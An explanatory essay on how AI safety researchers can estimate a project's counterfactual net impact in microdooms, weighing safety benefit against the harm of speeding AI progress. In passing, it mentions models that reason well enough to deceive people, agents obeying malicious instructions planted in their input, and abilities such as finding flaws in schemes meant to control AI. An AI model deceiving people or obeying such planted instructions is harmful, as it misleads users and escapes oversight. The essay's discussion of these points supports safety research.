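# Weighing a research project's expected impact against the best alternative, counting the harm of faster AI progress

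## What is being estimated

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Many safety researchers worry most about an existential catastrophe, an event that would permanently cut off humanity's long-term potential, for instance because people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They have more possible projects than time. Choosing among them is hard, partly because nobody knows in advance how much a project will help, and partly because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner, when people are less prepared.

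A project's estimated net impact is the good it would do minus the harm it would do by speeding up AI, leaving out any good or harm that would have happened without the project. The researcher can then compare this estimate with the one for the best other use of the same time.

### Where the question came from

This way of thinking about work comes from career advice in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, helped start the movement in Oxford in 2011, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. An early 80,000 Hours post, *Just what is making a difference*, which the organisation now marks as out of date, explains the central idea of comparing an action's result with what would otherwise have happened. In its example, a passenger in a car crash pushes the paramedics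 aside and gives first aid to his own mother. She survives with permanent spinal damage, though the paramedics would have healed her completely. His first aid saved her life, but its effect compared with letting the paramedics treat her was the spinal damage.

The philosopher MacAskill (2013) illustrated the same idea with numbers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie, a graduate, could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the next candidate would save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with her work and what would have happened without it, is therefore one life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company that someone else would have taken, she makes other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide enters the air than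 if her replacement had the job. 80,000 Hours later warned, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), against drawing quick conclusions from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, but it kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger applied the question to AI in a forum post, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (dated 6 August 2019 on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong). Krueger saw some consensus among safety researchers that they need not worry much about advancing AI in general. The best argument for this view was that someone else would soon do the same work. He mostly agreed, but it bothered him that the view was so convenient for researchers who wanted to carry on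 with their work, and who might have done so even after hearing a good case against it. As far as he knew, nobody had studied the question systematically. He proposed that one to four people spend some time on it, up to two years if it proved tractable, and write practical guidelines on when researchers should be concerned about advancing AI, how concerned they should be, and whether the concern should stop a project or only change how its results are released.

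### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities are what AI systems can do in general, as distinct from how safely they do it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making over a sequence of steps. Capabilities research tries to improve these abilities, while safety research tries to make the resulting models less likely to do harm. The two compete for resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers. In the paper's reference case, capabilities research gets 50 percent, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent.

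Capabilities and safety research also differ in what counts as success. A capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher has to give evidence that it will not do something, even when a hostile user pushes it or conditions change. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that a score of 99.9 percent on a test is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed, because those are the cases a safety researcher has to rule out.

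This sorts research by its aim, but a project's effects need not match its aim. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. She could build model B, which is safer and no more capable, or model C, which scores better on safety but is also more capable in general. They call model C's extra general ability a capabilities externality.

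The word "externality" comes from economics. According to the law professor Condon in *Is climate change an externality*, the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou observed in 1920 that private transactions could harm third parties who receive no compensation, so that prices fail to reflect the full cost. He proposed a tax equal to the cost of that harm. A safety team is in a similar position to a polluter who doesn't pay such a tax. The team gets the credit for the safer model, while the harm from faster AI progress falls on people outside the project. Because the team isn't charged for this harm, its estimate includes the harm only if someone on the team adds it.

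Safety work and capabilities work overlap partly because the same property of a model often serves both. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's analysis, truthfulness consists of accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty, and raising accuracy also raises general capability. Capabilities work can improve safety too. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. But greater ability can make a model less safe. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook summary in the AI Safety Book, points out that a language model that reasons better is better at avoiding harmful answers, and may also be better at deceiving people.

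Another reason is that companies cannot get much use out of a system they cannot control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that difficulties with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, may therefore slow capability development to some degree. If so, a researcher who resolves such a difficulty also lets capabilities advance faster.

Alignment and capabilities research also overlap in the knowledge they produce. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the example of a team that accidentally finds a more efficient way to train models while doing alignment research. Tan, in *Writing*, conjectured in May 2026 that AI companies have alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to their secrets about how to train capable models. Tan is guessing from outside the companies, but the conjecture fits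 the other examples.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concludes that no canonical line separates capability from alignment, and cites interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as work that belongs to both. The measurements are more mixed. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that many of the tests correlate highly with capabilities. This is good evidence that safety scores tend to rise as models improve in general, but weaker evidence about any one project, because a correlation across models does not show what a particular method adds to a particular model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds only a partial correlation between safety and capabilities. How often an agent correctly fills in a request to a software tool is largely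 independent of how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in its input. Training specifically for safe behaviour reduced such weaknesses by substantially more than general improvement would predict.

People disagree about how far a project can improve the abilities useful for safety without also speeding up AI progress in general. Some safety researchers want to make AI systems better at philosophical and conceptual reasoning, so that the systems can help with alignment research. The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against this because poor judgement on messy questions without a checkable answer holds back AI development as much as it holds back safety. A commenter who works on such a project replied that it is possible to improve one skill without improving another. For example, the commenter said, one of the last speakers of Ainu,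 a rare language, could surely make models much better at Ainu without making them any better at debating ethics in English. The commenter also thought that developers already push general abilities so hard that outsiders add little, and worried more about abilities that developers are not training, such as finding flaws in the schemes meant to keep an AI under control. The post's author said that successful cases of improving a narrow ability would count as evidence if nobody could use the same method for other purposes. Until there are more such cases, a researcher does better to estimate the overlap between safety gains and general AI progress for each project than to assume that it is zero or total.

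### The formula

Benefit and harm must both be expected values. A project's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The unit here is the microdoom, which *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom subtracts one millionth from the probability of catastrophe, whatever its starting level, so a 10 percent risk becomes 9.9999 percent. A project with a one-in-ten chance of averting 400 microdooms and a nine-in-ten chance of averting none has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 0 = 40 microdooms, although averting exactly 40 is not a possible outcome.

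Acceleration harm goes into the same unit, as the microdooms a project adds by bringing powerful AI closer. The net value is then:

**net value = (benefit − acceleration harm) × share that would not have happened anyway**

The multiplication follows from the definition of counterfactual impact. If a project has benefit *B* and harm *H*, and a share *s* of each would not have happened anyway, the world gets *B* − *H* with the project. Without it, other people produce the remaining share, so the world gets (1 − *s*)(*B* − *H*). The difference is *s*(*B* − *H*). Sophie's charity job has a benefit of ten lives, no harm and a share of one tenth, so its counterfactual impact is one life.

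The share discounts the harm just as it discounts the benefit, which is MacAskill's petrochemical argument in algebraic form. Because the share lies between 0 and 1, it can shrink a net harm but never turn it into a net good. At a share of 0, where someone else would have done the same work anyway, the project makes no difference.

Using a single share for both effects is a simplification. Another team might have produced the same safety benefit while publishing less of what helps developers. Then most of the benefit would have happened without the project, but most of the harm would not. The exact version, *s*₁*B* − *s*₂*H*, gives each effect its own share, so its sign can differ from that of *B* − *H*.

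The formula works whether faster AI progress is harmful or beneficial. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that capabilities can help or harm safety. A reader who thinks a particular speed-up lowers risk can enter a negative number for the harm, and subtracting that number increases the total benefit.

Subtracting harm from benefit assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh some harm, and not everyone works that way. The Center for AI Safety has a flat rule, stated on its *Research Projects* page, against pursuing research that improves safety by way of a model's general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and advise the more cautious to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Ratios and differences can rank projects differently. A project with a benefit of 2 and a harm of 0.1 has a ratio of 20 and a difference of 1.9, while a project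 with a benefit of 50 and a harm of 10 has a ratio of 5 and a difference of 40. Someone who wants the probability of catastrophe to be as low as possible should care about the difference, if the numbers are trustworthy. A flat rule has the advantage of not needing these numbers.

80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* holds that the ideal is to take the action with the greatest expected value compared with the counterfactual, but cautions that explicit calculation is often a poor way to find that action. Rules of thumb and intuition may do better. The formula is still useful to someone who relies on a rule of thumb, because it shows which quantities they are implicitly estimating.

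A positive net value does not yet settle the choice, because the year spent on one project is a year not spent on another. The yardstick is the maximum-impact benchmark, meaning the net expected value of the best option open to the person. The distance from it is the shortfall:

**shortfall = best option's net value − chosen option's net value**

The shortfall is zero for the best option and positive for anything worse, including projects that do a lot of good. It depends on what else the researcher could do, unlike the share, which depends on what other people would do if the researcher didn't do the project. The two are easy to confuse because both involve an alternative.

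### One researcher, three projects

Suppose a researcher has one year and three options. The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic and are not evidence about any real project.

| Option | Benefit (microdooms averted) | Acceleration harm (microdooms added) | Share that would not have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: an openly published monitoring method | 40 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Q: a general test of AI capabilities | 60 | 36 | 0.5 |
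| R: an audit tool for outside evaluators | 30 | 5 | 0.8 |

Project P is a method for monitoring an AI system while it works and catching signs of dangerous behaviour. Once the method is public, some developers will take it as a reason to give their systems longer and harder tasks, and the small harm estimate accounts for this. Project Q would show governments and companies what new models can do, which would greatly help people trying to prepare. It would also give every developer a target to train towards, so its harm is the largest of the three. Project R helps evaluators outside the AI companies inspect the companies' models. Its benefit is the smallest, but its share is the highest because few other people would have built it.

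A researcher would choose Q if they looked only at the benefit column, P if they wanted only to minimize harm, and R if their priority was doing work that nobody else would do.

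## Estimating how much good a project would do

Project P's benefit of 40 microdooms is hard to guess in one go. Researchers usually reach such a figure with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses together. For P the guesses, invented like the total, might be these:

| Factor | Guess | Product so far (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI | 20 percent | 200,000 |
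| Part of that risk that safety research could remove | one fifth | 40,000 |
| P's share of the removal, if P works and developers use it | 1 percent | 400 |
| Chance that P works | 25 percent | 100 |
| Chance that developers use it, given that it works | 40 percent | 40 |

The chance of use has to be the chance given that the method works. Developers adopt working methods more often than failed ones, so the adoption rate for all safety proposals is too low a figure to use here. Likewise, P's share has to be its share if everything goes well. An average project's share already allows for failure, so using it would count failure twice.

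The share is also the easiest factor to inflate. A field of 1,000 people puts in 10,000 working years over a decade, so an average year of work gets one ten-thousandth of the credit. P gets 1 percent of the credit if it works and developers use it. The chance of that is one in ten, so P's expected share is 0.1 percent, ten times that of an average year. That may be right if P is unusually good, but the researcher should be able to explain why it is.

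Halving any one factor halves the result, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. If each of the five guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of 32 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and a typical error is closer to a factor of five. P's estimate of 40 microdooms then represents a range of about 9 to 190.

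*The impact you might have working on AI safety* replaces most of these factors with dates. Its model has one probability distribution for the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives, and another for the year in which researchers solve alignment. In the model, humanity dies out if AGI comes first and is unsafe by default, but survives if the solution comes first. A researcher improves the odds by bringing the solution forward. The speed-up equals the employer's share of all alignment progress multiplied by how much the researcher speeds up the employer's work.

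Suppose an organisation makes 5 percent of the world's progress on alignment, and a researcher makes the organisation 1 percent faster for ten years. Alignment research then runs 0.05 percent faster, and the solution arrives 0.005 years, or about two days, sooner. Those two days matter only if AGI would have arrived during them. If AGI has a 5 percent chance per year of arriving around then, and a 40 percent chance of being fatal without the solution, the researcher lowers the probability of doom by 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0001, or 100 microdooms.

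An advantage of this method is that people know more about how much they speed up their own team than about their share of humanity's survival. The same calculation can also model AGI arriving sooner, so it can include the harm of acceleration. But it relies on assumptions that the model's author calls wrong: that progress on AGI and progress on alignment are independent, that alignment is either solved or not, and that nothing after 2100 counts. Independence is especially hard to accept because safety and capabilities research overlap.

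### What one more career adds

The estimates in the forum post that defines the microdoom are for whole careers, not projects, and are based on the size of the field. The main model assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of the workforce removing the same amount of risk. It also assumes that the current workforce is 350, that the ideal workforce is 100,000, and that reaching the ideal size would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

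A logarithmic curve that starts at zero with one person and reaches 20 points at 100,000 people gives almost the same answer. With *N* people, the field removes

**R(N) = 0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)**

and the 351st person adds 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005, or just under 50 microdooms. Each doubling of the workforce removes about 1.2 points of risk.

On this curve, the first 350 people removed about 10 points, half of what 100,000 people could remove. If the field has instead achieved little so far, all 20 points lie between 350 and 100,000 people, and the next career averts about 100 microdooms. A newcomer is therefore worth more if the field has done less, provided that the 20 points can still be removed.

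The workforce has grown since. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. With 1,100 people, the formula gives 16 microdooms averted by one more career. If the technical workforce kept growing by 21 percent a year after September 2025 and the non-technical workforce did not grow, the field had about 1,260 people by December 2026, and one more career averts about 14 microdooms. For comparison, P's invented benefit is 40 microdooms for a single year.

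Even 14 may be too high, because the count covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university pointed out that it omits many academics and others who do the same work elsewhere. Some of the listed groups also do a good deal besides AI safety, which inflates the count, but the commenter expected the omissions to be larger. Publication data support this. Of 954 papers from 2026 that a language model classified as frontier AI safety, only 150 involved a known safety organisation or funder. If the true workforce is 5,000, one more career averts between 3 and 4 microdooms.

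The same forum post includes a simpler estimate without diminishing returns. If growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

Its remaining version drops the assumption that everyone contributes equally. It uses a Pareto distribution, in which a few members account for most of the total, and assumes that 10 percent of people have 90 percent of the impact. If 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, they avert a mean of 286 microdooms each. The median is 31 and the 90th percentile is 269, both below the mean. An exact Pareto curve with these inputs gives a lower median, 25, and a lower 90th percentile, 118.

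A newcomer who has no idea where they will fall in the distribution should use the mean, because it accounts for their small chance of being among the few who matter most. That changes once they have evidence about themselves, such as published research or a failed first project. The mean also describes people already in the field. Employers tend to hire the strongest candidates first, so the next person to join may come from a weaker group.

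### Average and marginal impact

The mean of 286 has another problem, unrelated to talent. It is the field's average impact, 10 points divided by 350 people, but a person deciding whether to join needs the marginal impact, which is the difference one more person makes.

A career estimate from 2022 drew the same objection. Its author was weighing AI safety against an academic career, and made a table of the expected value of safety work under different opinions about AI and the long-run future. One step divided a 10 percent chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen by the expected number of people in the community. A commenter replied that 500 people would be much more than half as likely to avert the disaster as 1,000. The earliest researchers take on the most promising problems, so later ones add less than the average.

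On the logarithmic curve, the average impact per person is R(N)/N, and the marginal impact is close to 0.2 / (N × ln(100,000)). The average is therefore about ln(N) times the marginal impact, or 5.9 times for a field of 350 and 7.1 times for a field of 1,260. Someone who divides the field's total impact by its headcount overstates the next person's impact by a factor of about six or seven. This factor accounts for nearly all of the gap between the 286 microdooms of the Pareto version and the 49 of the logarithmic one.

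The commenter suggested dividing the credit among doublings of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality. The commenter thought that if each doubling reduced risk by 5 to 10 percent, the results would be similar to the table's but somewhat smaller. The author accepted the point and added a correction that depends on how much worse the field would do at half its size.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can know the shape of the curve. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation built around that researcher might succeed. If so, each extra person up to that size would add more than the one before, so the average would understate the marginal impact.

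Hiring gives this doubt some support. An overview of the field from spring 2026 expected training fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, while organisations struggled to find senior researchers to mentor them and experienced people to run operations. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, but a curve based on headcount gives that person the same value as the next junior researcher. Projects also differ in how much other work they make possible. If R, the audit tool, lets twenty evaluators do inspections they could not do before, its value depends on their work as well as on the year spent building it.

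### Why the estimates disagree

Two estimates from April 2026 used other units. An undergraduate choosing a career built a calculator that expresses safety work as an equivalent donation to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. The inputs were meant to be sceptical:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 percent, a figure credited to a forecasting group whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25 percent.
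- Each doubling of cumulative research removes 5 percent of whatever risk there is.
- The student graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years until AGI arrives. Beginners produce less than the average researcher, so this counts as 1.7 years out of a field total of 15,000.
- 30 percent of the work would not have happened anyway.
- About 90 billion present and future people are at stake.

By this estimate, the whole career does as much good as $13.6 million in donations, at $4,000 per life saved. The calculator then adjusts for the chance that AI soon makes ordinary donations redundant, either by ending poverty or by ending humanity. That chance makes donations less effective, so matching the career would take $18.4 million, or about $5.1 million for each year of work.

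The $5 million a year comes from a tiny change in risk. At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives. Dividing that by 90 billion gives 0.04 microdooms, or 0.13 before the discount for work that would have happened anyway. The dollar value looks large because so many lives depend on each microdoom.

The calculator and the logarithmic model use nearly the same estimate of how useful research is. The reduction of five percent per doubling is relative, so its size in percentage points depends on the starting risk. At a risk of 24 percent, it removes 1.2 points, the same as in the logarithmic model. At 0.75 percent, it removes less than 0.04 points. Most of the gap between the two results comes from the size of the risk, and much of the rest comes from the short career.

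The other April estimate concerns the value of an hour of a safety researcher's time. In its cautious case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percent. Only people alive today count, and each researcher saves about one life per year of work. In the central case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 5 percent, so each saves about one life for every five minutes of work.

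The central estimate of life-years saved per year of work is about 24,000 times the cautious estimate. The field's expected effect on the risk accounts for a factor of 250, the number of life-years at stake for a factor of 6, and the number of researchers and the number of years they work for a factor of 4 each.

With every result in microdooms per career, before any discount for work that others would have done, the estimates compare as follows:

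| Estimate | Risk removed by the field | Who shares the credit | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, original headcount | 1.2 points per doubling | 350 people | 49 |
| Logarithmic, December 2026 headcount | 1.2 points per doubling | 1,260 people | 14 |
| Straight line | 10 points | 9,650 newcomers | 10 |
| Pareto | 10 points | 350 people | 286 (mean), 31 (median) |
| Donation calculator | 0.04 points per doubling | 15,000 working years | 0.13 |
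| Value of an hour, central case | 2.5 points | 2,500 people | 10 |
| Value of an hour, cautious case | 0.01 points | 10,000 people | 0.01 |

The highest figure is nearly 29,000 times the lowest. Headcount explains a factor of 29, and how much risk the field removes explains a factor of 1,000.

That amount depends on how large the risk is and how much of it research can remove. Informed people disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, superforecasters, who have strong records on real-world questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and specialists put it at 3 percent. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment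 before 2100 from any cause. The microdoom models assume that research can lower the risk by 20 percentage points, which is possible only if the risk is at least 20 percent.

Nobody has measured how much of the risk research can remove. The calculator's figure of 5 percent per doubling comes from the comment on the 2022 table, and the student who built the calculator said it was the parameter they were least sure of.

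A researcher choosing between safety projects often does not need to settle how large the risk is or how powerful research is. Both factors enter the benefits of P, Q and R in the same way, so an error in either scales all three benefits equally and does not change their order. The projects differ in their share, their chance of success and their chance of use, which the researcher can more easily find out about. The size of the risk and the power of research matter again when the benefit has to outweigh a harm that does not scale with them, or when the alternative is a project outside AI safety.

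### Lives in the distant future

The 2022 table mainly showed that safety work looks enormously valuable unless someone confidently believes three things at once: that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway. One commenter observed that much of the value in the larger figures came from the huge number of possible future people. The commenter also warned against using that number as a reason to choose AI safety over other work for the long-run future, since a large future raises the value of that work too.

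In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad objects to how such figures are calculated. His main example is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by only 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of a microdoom, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

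Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but thinks it makes the task look easier than it is. Those 10¹⁶ people exist only if humanity survives all ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is a constant *r*, the chance of that is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* can be at most about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk above one in ten. On those assumptions, the apparently tiny improvement requires every century to become tens of thousands of times safer, and people alive today can do little to make distant centuries safer.

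He also objects that background risk remains, since people who survive an AI catastrophe may still die in a later war or pandemic. Preventing the AI catastrophe therefore does not secure the whole future. He adds that the population might stay far below a billion even if humanity lasts.

The best reply is that the risk need not be constant. A commenter on Thorstad's post supposed ten dangerous centuries, each with a one-in-ten chance of extinction, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million would then lower the probability of extinction this century by 10⁻⁹. Humanity has a 39 percent chance of surviving the other nine dangerous centuries, and if it does, about 10¹⁵ people will live after them. The expected gain is therefore roughly 400,000 lives (the commenter's own figure, 1.4 million, is too high for these assumptions). Someone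 who gives this picture only a 5 percent chance of being right should still expect a gain of about 20,000 lives from this tiny reduction in risk.

So the dispute depends on whether humanity will ever become that safe. Thorstad has written elsewhere that the large estimates fail unless humanity does. The commenter cited space settlement as one way this could happen and found it hard to justify a probability below 5 percent. The benefit would be so large that even a low probability is enough for the commenter's argument, but its size also makes the result depend heavily on that probability, which neither of them can test.

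Measuring projects in microdooms removes much of this dispute from the estimate. Averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation if only the 8 billion people alive today count, 90,000 using the donation calculator's estimate of 90 billion, and 10 billion using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶. People who disagree by a factor of a million about the value of survival can still agree that P averts 40 microdooms and R averts 30. Background risk and future population affect the value of a microdoom, but that value is the same for both projects.

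The definition of a microdoom doesn't include a date, so a project's value in microdooms still depends on the period considered. In the commenter's example, a project that reduces this century's risk by one microdoom raises the chance of surviving all ten dangerous centuries by only 0.39 microdooms. Two researchers who agree about the project's effects could report different values, one giving 1 and the other 0.39. Naming a cause and a deadline, such as a catastrophe from AI before 2100, removes the ambiguity.

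## Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Project P's benefit of 40 microdooms is the difference between a world that has the monitoring method and a world that never gets one. How much of that benefit would have happened anyway depends on what other people would do without the researcher. They might fill the same job, publish the same result later, or leave the work undone.

### A job that another candidate would fill

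If we ignore what the next candidate does instead, MacAskill's Sophie seems to save only one more life a week than that candidate would have. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a longer chain, in which a software developer takes a job at one charity, the runner-up goes to a second, and the person the second would have hired goes to a third.

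Suppose three charities each hire one developer, and the available developers would produce 10, 9, 8 and 7 units of good a year at any of them. With the best developer in the pool, the charities get 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 units. Without her, they get 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. She adds 3 units to their total, although she is only 1 better than the runner-up. The second and third developers are hired either way, so her overall contribution is her 10 units minus the 7 the fourth developer would have produced, plus any good the fourth developer does elsewhere. If the third charity would otherwise have hired nobody, she adds all 10.

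A candidate's share depends heavily on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs. AI safety is short of senior researchers, so an experienced research lead's share is probably much higher than a recent graduate's. 80,000 Hours recommends asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire you.

An estimate can also include this discount twice. The logarithmic curve for careers already compares a field of 1,260 people with a field of 1,261, so a newcomer's impact needs a further discount only if somebody else would have filled the post.

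Money has alternative uses too. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Because total donations are a roughly constant fraction of national income, another charity would probably have received the money eventually, so the fundraiser does good only if their charity uses it better. Similarly, a safety project that wins a grant from a fixed budget does good only if it uses the money better than the project that would otherwise have received it.

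### Results that would come later, or never

Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this case to separate the discovery's influence, which was huge, from the value of Scheele making it, which was at most the value of knowing about oxygen two years sooner. Such near-ties still happen. Bikard (2013) compiled a dataset of 578 recent simultaneous discoveries, but because it includes only ties, it can't be used to estimate how often a discovery has no rival.

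Making progress slightly earlier can still do a lot of good. Shulman, writing for the 80,000 Hours blog, took the World Health Organization's figure of 781,000 malaria deaths in 2009 and assumed that progress would eventually bring deaths to zero. Moving that whole process one year earlier would save 781,000 lives, and moving it 40 seconds earlier would save one.

Suppose a safety team publishes a method that will be useful for five years, until newer AI systems make it obsolete. Without the team, a rival would publish the same method six months later, and it would become obsolete on the same date. The world would then have the method for 4.5 years instead of 5. If the method does the same amount of good each year, the team adds 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 of its total value. If that total is 40 microdooms, the team's contribution is 4 microdooms.

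In general, a lead is worth the good the result does before the rival would have published, so its value depends on when that good comes. A method for catching dangerous behaviour might do nearly all its good in the fifth year, when AI systems are most capable, in which case a six-month lead at the start is worth almost nothing. A finding that changes a law three months after publication might do nearly all its good during the lead.

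Nobody knows the rival's date in advance, so the lead should be an average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone else would publish in six months, a 30 percent chance that it would take two years, and a 20 percent chance that nobody would do it within the five years. The average lead is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.85 years, which gives a share of 0.37. More than half of this comes from the 20 percent chance that nobody else would have done the work. Using only the most likely delay, six months, would give a share of 0.1 instead of 0.37.

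A lead can also carry over to later work. A comment on the LessWrong post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* imagines a science with one important discovery a year, each dependent on the last. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 would then bring every later discovery forward by a year as well. The lead carries over only if later discoveries were held up by the earlier one, rather than by a lack of money or computing power.

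Publishing first also affects how a rival team spends its time. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* counts some of the second team's effort as wasted, so a team that publishes early frees its rivals to do something else. A commenter thought none of that effort was wasted, because a group that has nearly made a discovery understands it at once and can build on it. Both effects are plausible, and a researcher who knows the rival team can ask what it would do next.

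Some projects are at the other extreme, where nobody else would attempt them. The philosopher Richard Montague applied tools from logic to the meaning of ordinary sentences, and *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* judges that without him nobody would have done so for a long time. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers who want a large counterfactual impact to study cases like this one rather than famous near-simultaneous discoveries. Project R, the audit tool, is closest to this case. But a project with a high share can still have little impact if its benefit is small, and other people may be avoiding it because it is a bad idea. A share of 1 on a benefit of 5 microdooms is worth 5 microdooms, while a share of 0.2 on a benefit of 40 is worth 8.

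A project's net impact can even be negative, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a new project may stop someone else from setting up a better version. If P averts 40 microdooms but discourages a team whose method would have averted 50, P leaves the world 10 microdooms worse off. The formula's share runs from 0 to 1 and cannot represent this, so the researcher has to subtract the outcome without P from the outcome with P directly.

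### "Someone else will do it within six months"

People often defend work that advances AI capabilities, including the disputed case of training models on human feedback, by arguing that someone else would have done it anyway. Suppose a project would avert 10 microdooms and add 30, for a net value of −20. If someone else would do the same project six months later, and its effects are spread evenly over five years, the project's share of those effects is 0.1 and its net value is −2. The project is then much less harmful, but it still does more harm than good. To get a positive number, its defender has to discount the harm but not the benefit, which gives 10 − 3 = 7.

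80,000 Hours saw people wrongly dismiss both the harm of a job and the good they could do at an excellent charity because someone else would do the work anyway. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the half that the person adds is still large.

The share of the harm to count differs from the share of the benefit when the substitute would do the work differently. Suppose a careful team's method would add 4 microdooms, and a careless rival's version, published six months later, would add 10 if it were in use for all five years. Without the careful team, the rival's version is in use for 4.5 years and adds 9. The careful team lowers the harm by 5 if its version leads the rival to drop the project, but prevents none if the rival publishes anyway. Anyone relying on this exception therefore needs a reason to think going first will change what the rival does.

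The benefit may also depend on who does the work. Governments might trust an audit tool built by independent evaluators but not the same tool built by the company being audited. If the company would have built it within six months, most of the harm would have happened without the evaluators, but they would still account for most of the benefit.

On some moral views, the discount never applies to harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it. Someone who holds such a view can still use the share to estimate what will happen, but not to excuse taking part.

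The six-month estimate is often the weakest part of the argument. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post on LessWrong, warns researchers against assuming that an idea they find obvious is obvious to everyone. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a language model write out its reasoning step by step. According to the post, people around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and the delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter replied that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside AI companies had discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. The two sides disagree in hindsight about whether the lead was years or nothing, so a confident estimate of six months for a future result deserves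 even less trust.

### When everyone gives the same excuse

The post's other objection is that if every alignment researcher reasons this way, their small accelerations will quickly add up. Whether this defeats the argument depends on how the harms combine.

If 100 researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by one day, together they bring it forward by more than three months. Each can still estimate their own impact correctly by counting one day of harm against their own benefit. The estimates leave out the combined harm only if each researcher rounds one day down to zero.

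The post also argues that early steps compound, and illustrates this with a graph in which a slight early advance brings catastrophe much closer. Commenters pointed out that the advance in the graph was a third to a half of all the time remaining. On an exponential curve, a team that jumps ahead by six months of the field's progress brings each later milestone forward by only six months. The post's defenders answered that an early advance also attracts investment sooner, which could lengthen the lead, but they didn't estimate by how much.

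Harms that duplicate each other are a more serious problem for the argument. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it, where the first release does all 10 million units of damage. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, yet together they caused all of the damage. More careful individual estimates would not reveal this, because no one person could have prevented the damage. An agreement among the ten could have prevented it, and one person's refusal helps only if it makes such an agreement more likely.

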